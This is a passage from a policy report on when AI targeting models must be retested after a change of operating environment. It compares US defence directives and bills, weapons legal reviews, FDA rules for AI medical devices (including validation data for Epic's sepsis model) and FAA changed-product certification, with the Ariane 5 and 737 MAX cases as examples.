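On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue it, until 3 September, and required a review of the directive every year. On 24 July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as pending and urged tighter definitions. No new text appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum doesn't require publication, so officials could be working from a version that outsiders have not seen.

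The memorandum is ambiguous about retesting. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials under time pressure might consider a new round of tests for each theatre to be such a barrier. But it also requires rigorous testing, and requires the military's AI to be both reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

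Those two definitions could lead the rewrite in opposite directions. If the drafters build on reliability, they would have to write down the given conditions, and operating outside them would be a natural reason to require new tests. If they build on robustness, they might argue, with little support from present evidence, that a robust model can already cope with the forest. The most accurate of the ten networks that Liu and colleagues tested identified only a third of vehicles after a move from open ground to cluttered terrain. Showing that a model is robust would itself require tests in conditions chosen to differ from those in training.

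The memorandum also gave the secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI, including methods for sustaining systems in service. This less noticed requirement may matter as much as the rewrite, because the methods could supply the measure that "substantially differ" lacks. The memorandum also calls for a plan for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

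### Bills in Congress

Several bills introduced in June 2026 would write retesting rules into law. On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It would bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that can act without human supervision unless the operational test director certifies its testing. That testing would have to include "retesting following any significant software update or change in operational environment".

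The bill's retesting clause states an environmental trigger more plainly than any of the other American texts, and it doesn't depend on a modification, but its wording is open to dispute. The word "significant" may apply only to software updates, in which case any change of environment would require retesting, even from one grassy field to another. If it applies to both updates and changes of environment, the bill has the same problem as "substantially". The clause is also a condition for fielding, so a lawyer could argue that it no longer applies once the weapon is in service, which is when most changes of environment happen. It covers only weapons that can act unsupervised, so it would exclude a model that suggests targets to a drone pilot.

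Senator Adam Schiff's bill, S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, followed on 8 June. It borrows much of the directive's structure and tightens it in several places. For modified weapons, it replaces "substantially differ" with "materially differ" and drops the condition that the change must fall outside the earlier approval, so a broad first approval would no longer exempt a weapon from review. But the rule still applies to a "variant of an existing weapon system", so an unmodified weapon in a new theatre would probably escape it, as it does now.

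The bill's monitoring rule goes further than the directive's. It would require continuous monitoring, as far as possible, of weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets. Monitors would look for changes that call for more testing or a new legal review, and would have to check whether the weapon still functions as intended. A model that misses half the tanks in snow would fail that check, so the bill would close the gap in the directive's rule.

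Schiff's bill is also the only one of these texts that names a particular environment. A supervised weapon that defends a base would lose its exemption if its engagement zone included a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would then have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects in "high-clutter environments". This rule is easy to apply because a commander can check on a map whether a base is next to a city. It also fits the effect of base rates, since a weapon with the same error rates will make a larger share of its target identifications in error where civilians make up more of what it observes. Weapons that defend drones would keep their exemption, even though the drones may fly over the same city.

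The annual defence authorisation act is the bill most likely to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would write the directive's review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository for reports of failures and near misses. Those reports could eventually show which changes of environment do the most harm. The draft draws mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's proposal, though the association's summary does not mention the retesting clause.

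The draft would make the operational test director responsible for ensuring that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", wording almost identical to the directive's. The director's office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Enacting the draft would matter mainly because the Pentagon cannot rewrite a statute as it can a directive. If Congress enacts the 2023 review process, including its rule for modified weapons, a later directive could add triggers for review but could not drop that rule.

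Neither chamber's bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9 about a week later. The House version separately requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. A vote to move towards debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, and supporters tried again on 27 July, according to LegiScan's record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The matter was still open three months later, when the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

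### Legal reviews of weapons

Additional Protocol I of 1977 is a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The United States signed Additional Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty. The Department of Defense has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s anyway, as a matter of policy. Its directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires a legal review of their intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification". Read literally, this does not require a new review when only the operating environment changes.

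Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, reviewers ask whether a weapon belongs to a banned class, whether its intended use is calculated to cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. For most weapons, the answers don't depend on where the weapon is used. A rifle that is lawful in a desert is also lawful in a city, and it remains a lawful weapon even if a soldier breaks the law by firing it at civilians.

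In 2006, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on reviews for parties to the protocol. The ICRC takes a broad view of what needs review, including existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons modified after passing a review. The guidance also covers how a force intends to use a weapon under its doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement. The ICRC asks reviewers to consider technical evidence such as the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism.

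This guidance applies fairly clearly to software updates. If developers retrain a model to recognise trucks as well as tanks, they have changed what the weapon does, and it needs a new review. The guidance applies less clearly when a unit takes the old model into a new environment, such as a forest, because nobody has modified the weapon. The best argument for a review would be that the move introduces a new method of warfare. That is plausible if the army writes new doctrine for using loitering munitions in towns, but much less so if a unit drives into town under its old orders.

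A stronger argument starts from the use that the first review assumed. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol explains that a state must assess a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. If reviewers expected the weapon to be used in open desert, they determined only that it was lawful there. Once the army intends to use it in towns, the expected use has changed, and nobody has made the determination that Article 36 requires for that use.

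This matters more for a targeting model than for a rifle. The protocol prohibits attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and a weapon that fires on a model's labels may meet that requirement in one place but not in another. In the invented example, 91 percent of the model's target labels are correct near the front line, but only 9 percent are correct in the city. A reviewer who saw only the front-line figure might reasonably approve an autonomous weapon that used the model. The city figure would make it hard to argue that the same weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians there.

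Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan attacks to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and the United States also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. These duties apply to each attack, so a commander who uses the weapon in a new environment, such as a city, must take account of local conditions whether or not lawyers have reopened the weapon's legal review. Opponents of reopening the review can cite this safeguard, but the commander can't apply it well without knowing how often the model is wrong in that city. The duty to take precautions therefore creates a practical need for local test results, though it doesn't explicitly require anyone to produce them.

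A new environment alone doesn't clearly reopen a legal review under Article 36, and it probably doesn't under American policy. Reviewers can avoid the question by finding a weapon lawful only for the conditions in which testers measured its accuracy. Any plan to use it elsewhere then needs a new opinion. Schiff's bill would have a similar effect by requiring officials to watch for environmental changes that call for another legal review.

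### British policy and the Geneva talks

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional writing, Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas for human control of weapons, all resting on a common legal basis. That basis doesn't fully extend to weapon reviews, because Article 36 binds the United Kingdom but not the United States.

British policy addresses new environments more directly than Directive 3000.09. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI principles call for regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly when the system learns over time or is used in a new context. JSP 936, the ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts those principles into practice across a system's life. A brigade that takes an unmodified model into a forest is using it in a new context. The policy also applies to the ministry's use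 of AI in general, so a British model that only suggests targets would be covered even if it were not part of a weapon.

The British wording has the opposite weakness to the American because "new context" has no lower limit. Read literally, it would require new tests after every detectable difference. Someone still has to decide which contexts are new enough to matter, just as someone in the Pentagon has to interpret "substantially".

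International talks have concentrated instead on limiting how autonomous weapons are used. Since 2017, a group of government experts has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In its 2023 report, the group concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. It then began drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

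Limiting where a weapon may be used could remove some of the need for retesting. A state that confines a weapon to the desert where it was tested does not need to know how it performs in a forest. But a limit on area is a poor substitute for a limit on conditions, because conditions can change within the area. The same ten square kilometres can be covered in dry grass in August and snow in January, or fill with refugees overnight, and the weapon would then be operating in conditions it was not tested in.

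## When must a medical device that uses AI be tested or approved again?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also has to decide which changes to a tested system need new approval. Its instructions are far more detailed than the Pentagon's on what "substantially differ" means. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through 510(k), a route for moderate-risk devices. The FDA clears a device by this route if the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

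### Changes that need a new submission

A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in the device's intended use. "Significantly" is about as vague as the Pentagon's "substantially", and FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) notes that manufacturers and the agency have sometimes interpreted it differently. But the medical rule depends on how a change could affect the device's performance, which the Pentagon's wording leaves out.

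The word "could" makes the rule strict. If a manufacturer's risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, it must submit the change even if its routine tests go well. Improvements count too. To make these judgements more consistent, the FDA gives manufacturers a series of questions about each software change:

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Keep a record |
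| Does it only restore the device to its last cleared specification? | Keep a record |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | New submission likely |
| Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? | New submission likely |
| Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | New submission likely |

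Serious harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. Manufacturers answer the questions themselves. If every answer is no, they only have to keep a record. FDA investigators can ask to see their reasoning later.

The FDA wrote the guidance for software in general, but part of it suits neural networks well. Software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics can't give their probability. When a manufacturer can't estimate how likely harm is, it should judge the risk by severity alone.

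Manufacturers must also compare each new version of a device with the last version the FDA cleared. If five updates each lower the detection rate by one percentage point, each drop looks trivial on its own, but after the fifth update the manufacturer must assess a five-point drop from the cleared device.

These rules give manufacturers a reason not to retrain a model. Retraining usually aims to improve performance, so it will often require a new submission, but leaving an ageing model unchanged does not. The Pentagon's directive creates a similar incentive. In 2022, Congress gave medical device manufacturers a way to avoid this problem.

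### Changes approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan lists future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without another submission. Agency officials stressed in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional.

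The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Like the December 2024 edition, it calls for a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. In one of the 2024 edition's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer sells software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer has tested the software on certain X-ray machines. It now wants to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and to extend the software to other machines.

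In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists the changes and the performance it expects from each. It also states how often it will update the software, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

The modification protocol has four parts:

- **Data management** covers how the manufacturer will collect images from the new machines, and how it will establish whether each tube really was misplaced. It must keep the test images separate from the training images, and they should generally come from several different hospitals.
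- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what will prompt the work, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift in the data.
- **Performance evaluation** fixes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the latest one.
- **Update procedures** cover how the new version will reach hospitals, what users will be told, and how the manufacturer will monitor results afterwards.

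For the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then of all the changes together, because changes can interact. For example, retraining might improve performance on the old machines but worsen it on the new ones.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer collects the images, retrains the model and runs the tests. In the FDA's example, the detection rate rises to the target, and performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones. The manufacturer then updates the label, records the change and releases the new version without going back to the FDA.

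Statistical equivalence is harder to show than the absence of a significant difference, since a small test can miss a real difference. Testers choose a margin in advance and then must show that the true difference is very probably smaller. If the software finds 90 percent of misplaced tubes on both kinds of machine and the margin is five percentage points, testers would need about 617 misplaced tubes from each kind of machine to have an 80 percent chance of passing, by the usual approximation. With a margin of ten points, they would need about 155. The example doesn't specify a margin, so much depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the FDA accepts.

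### Failed tests and changes outside the plan

If the new version fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Otherwise hospitals keep the version they have.

A significant change that the plan doesn't list still usually needs a new submission. In another of the FDA's examples, software that analyses pictures of skin has a plan covering additional phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two such phones after testing them, but it needs a new submission to use a thermal camera. A plan can also cover retraining for a particular group within the population for which the FDA authorised the device, but the manufacturer has to apply again to include patients from outside that population.

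Even a listed change needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer). The FDA would require a new submission because the new results are no longer measured against the standard it reviewed. If a manufacturer ignores its plan, the agency can go to court or seize devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) confirms that the August 2025 version of the guidance also covers when a modification requires a new submission.

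### The same device in a different hospital

All these rules apply when a manufacturer changes a device or its intended use. If a hospital with older and sicker patients uses the feeding-tube software unchanged, the rule for new submissions does not apply, as long as those patients fall within the cleared use. A use such as "hospitalised adults" would cover almost any hospital. An approved weapon that moves unmodified from desert to forest is in a similar position. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged.

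The best-known evidence that moving a model between hospitals matters comes from one that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018 without FDA clearance, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Because the FDA didn't clear the model, its history isn't evidence of how well the agency's rules work. Congress has exempted from FDA regulation some software that advises doctors, provided the doctors can review the basis for its advice.

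In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported, where guessing would score 0.5. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, while raising alerts for 18 percent of patients. Those figures imply that only about 12 percent of the patients flagged had sepsis.

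The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. The Michigan researchers defined sepsis by official diagnostic criteria, while Epic's definition relied on the treatment patients received. Different definitions can produce different test results even for the same model and the same patients.

Later comparisons are more convincing because they applied one definition of sepsis everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Version 1 of Epic's model uses fixed coefficients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*), so its formula doesn't adapt to a new hospital. Its AUC still ranged from 0.65 in one of the four systems to 0.84 in another. Differences in patients, care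 and record-keeping must account for most of that range.

Version 2, released in 2022, was better in all four systems. Epic's newer model can also learn from a hospital's own records, and each system had fine-tuned it on local data before use. To compare the results, Wong and colleagues set the alert level in each system so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | False-alarm rate | Precision |
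|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The model still needed local testing after local retraining. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert level of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of Michigan's cases, and only a local test could show how many fewer. AUC was also a poor guide to precision. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, MetroHealth's error rates would have given a precision of about 50 percent.

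Length of stay may explain some of the difference in false alarms. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and one high score is enough to raise an alert. A typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan but 11 at MetroHealth, so the model had many more chances to raise a false alarm at Michigan. A targeting model used to monitor a road for a day instead of an hour could also raise more false alarms, even if the road and the traffic haven't changed.

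Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the model on their own patients, which many hospitals don't do before adopting such tools. Research on other medical AI has reached similar conclusions. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that models for reading heart traces lost accuracy to varying degrees between institutions. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls to test models at each site before use and to keep checking them afterwards, since success on one outside dataset doesn't guarantee success on the next. *From promise to practice* found that fewer than 20 percent of more than 220 validation studies in abdominal radiology had included any test on outside data.

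Conditions can also change at a hospital that already uses the device. According to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a new scanner, a different scanning protocol or an unexpected change in how common a disease is can make a model less accurate. The hospital may not think of any of these as a change to the AI.

### Monitoring devices in use

The FDA has begun to address this gap, but most of its work is still in draft or under consultation. MedTech Dive reports that in January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, which covers monitoring for models that become less accurate over time. The guidance was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

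On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The topics included triggers for reassessment, but the request set no new expectations for manufacturers, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*. Congress later ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after deployment. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them.

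The most practical step so far is a contract with ECRI, a nonprofit organisation, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026 and was still looking for hospitals to take part, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they start using a device, who has the authority to take it offline.

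### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Before a deployment, armed forces could set the detection and false-alarm rates a model must achieve in the new theatre, as a manufacturer sets acceptance limits in its plan. Nobody could then lower the standard after seeing a disappointing result.

Finding out whether the model has met those limits is much harder for a force than for a hospital. Hospitals usually learn and record the true diagnosis later, both for patients the model flagged and for those it missed. Emory's six hospitals recorded 1,880 sepsis cases in two months, or about 31 a day. By the same formula as for targets, detecting a fall in the detection rate from 60 to 50 percent takes about 151 cases, which Emory could collect in five days. A force entering a new theatre may not see 151 confirmed enemy vehicles in its first month and may never learn about many of those its model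 missed.

A medical model can influence the labels used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert from the model could prompt a doctor to do both. This probably had little effect on the overall count in their study, since sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after hospitals introduced the new model. The problem is more serious for a force that relies on its own strike reports, because its model helps choose which objects anyone examines.

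Medicine also has no enemy trying to make its models fail. A new disease can make a model unreliable, as COVID-19 did, but it doesn't spread because the model is bad at recognising it. A phone camera that meets the skin software's minimum specification today will still meet it next year. An opponent who learns a targeting model's limits can look for conditions that fall within those limits on paper but still defeat the model, so a military force can't rely on a passed test for as long as a hospital can.

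Finally, a hospital can withdraw a failing model while care continues. If it switches off the sepsis alerts, doctors and nurses still look for sepsis by their ordinary methods. In the cases that version 2 caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors had recognised the illness, depending on the health system, so losing that warning could harm some patients. A force could likewise switch off a model that only suggests where a drone should look again, and leave the search to its analysts. But a crew defending a base against missiles may have no other defence during the minutes when it discovers that its system is wrong.

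## When must a changed aircraft be certified again?

A hospital can start using an unmodified medical device on very different patients without testing it first. Airlines have less freedom, because an aircraft's approval covers the conditions in which it may fly as well as its design. Before an airline can fly outside those conditions, someone has to get the approval extended, even if the aircraft hasn't changed.

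In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. It also keeps amending its safety standards. When a manufacturer changes an old design, the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines whether the old standards or the new ones apply.

### How the changed product rule works

The federal rule, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires a change and every area of the aircraft it affects to meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change, with some exceptions. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the manufacturer may use earlier standards, but none older than those in the original certificate. Even for a significant change, it may use these earlier standards in areas the change does not affect, or where the latest standard would be impractical or would not materially improve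 safety. Light aircraft have a broader exception.

The FAA's advisory circular *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) sets out the steps. The manufacturer first describes its change and adds any earlier related changes that did not bring in newer standards. For example, if it wants to raise an airliner's weight by 5 percent after earlier increases of 4 and 3 percent, it must treat the change as an increase of about 12 percent, which the FAA classes as significant because it exceeds 10 percent.

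Next, the manufacturer checks whether the change is so extensive that most of the earlier evidence no longer applies. If so, the aircraft needs a new type certificate. This would happen, for example, if a helicopter's main rotor and tail rotor were replaced with two main rotors. For lesser changes, the manufacturer groups related changes and proposes whether each group is significant, and the FAA makes the final decision. A change is automatically significant if any of the features in the first column below no longer holds. The last column adds comparable changes to a targeting model, which the circular does not discuss.

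| What no longer holds | Example from the FAA | Comparable change to a targeting model |
|---|---|---|
| General configuration | Turboprops replace piston engines | Developers add radar to a model that used only a camera |
| Principles of construction | Composites replace metal in the main structure | Developers switch to a different type of neural network |
| Assumptions used for certification | The aircraft gains approval to fly in icing conditions | A brigade takes the model from desert to forest |

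After a significant change, the manufacturer has to apply the latest standards to everything the change affects, including unmodified parts. If the manufacturer adds a fuel tank, for example, the whole fuel system may count as affected, because fuel now moves between the old tanks and the new one.

A change that is not significant may still need new evidence. The FAA classifies a switch from steel to carbon brakes as not significant, but the manufacturer must still certify the new brakes under the existing standards. The classification determines which edition of the standards the evidence must meet. Targeting models do not have decades of published standards to choose between, so the useful part of the rule for them is how it classifies changes.

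### The assumptions behind a certificate

Moving a targeting model to a new environment does not change its configuration or construction, but it invalidates an assumption, such as the testers' assumption that vehicles would stand on open ground. An official who applied the FAA's assumptions test would compare the forest with the evidence behind the approval. Under the Pentagon's phrase "substantially differ", an official might only judge how different the forest looks from the desert.

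Under FAA guidance, the same change could be significant for one airliner and not for another, depending on what each was originally designed to do. On a long overwater flight, a twin-engine airliner must be able to reach an airport if one engine fails, and its extended-operations (ETOPS) approval limits how long that diversion may take. The FAA normally treats a longer diversion time as a significant change. If the manufacturer originally designed the aircraft for the longer time, however, the change is generally not significant, because the original assumptions remain valid and the earlier results still apply, with predictable effects.

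By this reasoning, a steeper viewing angle would be a minor change for a targeting model if the original tests had included that angle, and a serious one if they had not. The reasoning would be harder to apply to an angle between two tested ones, because a neural network's results there are hard to predict.

Aviation has no general numerical threshold for changes in operating conditions either. The FAA sets thresholds of 10 percent for changes in weight and thrust, but says only that some expansions of the operating envelope may not be significant, depending on their extent.

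Manufacturers and other companies that advise the FAA have complained about this vagueness. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) calls the current definition of the assumptions difficult to apply consistently, especially outside the FAA's own examples. The committee proposes a definition that explicitly includes environments and intended uses. Its examples of changes that could invalidate the assumptions include a new operating environment and a switch from crewed to autonomous flight. The FAA has not adopted the proposal.

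The proposed threshold would suit targeting models badly. Under it, the assumptions would fail only if hazards changed so much that the manufacturer could not reuse its original approach to showing compliance, for example because it needed new test methods. But testers can count how many labelled vehicles a model finds in a desert, use the same method in a forest, and get a very different result.

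### Limits on use

The changed product rule takes effect only when someone applies to change a type certificate. For an unmodified aircraft, the main protection is the set of operating limits in its approved flight manual. These include maximum speeds, weights and altitudes, and the kinds of operation allowed, such as flight at night or in icing. 14 CFR 91.9 forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft outside these limits. Pilots may depart from them only as far as an emergency requires.

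The FAA approves these limits with the design, so a manufacturer that wants to widen them has to apply for a change to the product. Directive 3000.09 probably has no equivalent requirement for an unmodified weapon that moves to a new environment.

Some operations require approval of the airline as well as the aircraft. A US airline generally needs this approval to fly a twin-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport. It needs another to fly north of 78 degrees latitude, for which it must show how it will keep fuel from freezing and recover passengers stranded at a remote airport. The aircraft must also carry at least two cold-weather suits for the crew. An airline may be barred from a polar route that another airline flies with identical aircraft, because approval also depends on the operator's preparations.

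Military airworthiness authorities set similar limits. In Britain, a document called the Release to Service sets the configurations and limits within which crews may fly each type of aircraft. The US Navy uses flight clearances for the same purpose. An armed force may therefore have written limits on the temperatures in which a drone can fly, but none on the terrain where operators may rely on its targeting model.

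### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4. The changed product rule did not apply to this European rocket, but its engineers made the kind of mistake that the assumptions test is meant to prevent.

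The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement. One part of the software aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this allowed a countdown to resume quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but engineers kept it so the two rockets would have the same software.

During alignment, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such operations and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small enough.

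They were right about Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 horizontal velocity built up five times as fast, and the number became too large to convert. The backup unit shut down, and about 0.05 seconds later so did the active unit, which ran the same software. The main computer processed that unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles so far that aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

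The engineers had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects under harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5. But they had never tested it on Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. They simulated the whole flight with software models in place of the real units, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

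A written limit might also have prevented the accident. The unit's specification did not state the restrictions on use that followed from its design, and the board wanted such declarations to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. If the specification had given a maximum horizontal velocity, an engineer could have compared it with the planned trajectory. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that, after the accident, the programme undertook to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics and to share information more systematically about how each item of equipment would be used in flight. For a targeting model, the equivalent information is where the force intends to fight.

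### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a change to the existing 737, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. The new aircraft had to meet standards ranging from those of 1967, when the FAA certified the first 737, to some that took effect after Boeing applied. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

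The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up when it was already at a steep angle to the airflow. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, a function that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes how Boeing designed MCAS for medium speeds and later extended it to low ones. After a revision in March 2016, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and Boeing still classified an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

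That classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, in line with FAA guidance. In the simulator, Boeing reproduced the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause, but not the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. On both accident flights, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, and also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

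The day before the first crash, MCAS activated on the same aircraft with a different crew, who switched off the electric trim and landed safely. According to the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew what to do. A designer who relies on an operator to catch a targeting model's mistakes makes a similar assumption, as the US Army did with the Patriot before 2003. Testing that assumption requires realistic failures, with the alarms and distractions that would accompany them.

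The FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the aircraft's certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. They thought the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human factors. They also found that the certification documents had not kept up with changes to MCAS, and that nobody had adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the system.

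The FAA circular allows for reclassifying a change if the design evolves during certification. But the FAA can do this only if it knows what has changed, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's awareness of MCAS was inadequate. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to a unit within Boeing, where some engineers reportedly came under undue pressure. The draft crew manual had described MCAS, but that material was removed, and as a result the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the function. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

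The second MAX crash also shows that a new instruction may achieve little. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew apparently did switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

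### The reform law of 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can operate critical flight controls or change the flight path without a pilot's command, as MCAS could. The FAA may not delegate findings of compliance until it has reviewed and validated the human-factors assumptions behind them. The law also tightened oversight of delegation more generally, according to *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal* on the trade site AeroXplorer.

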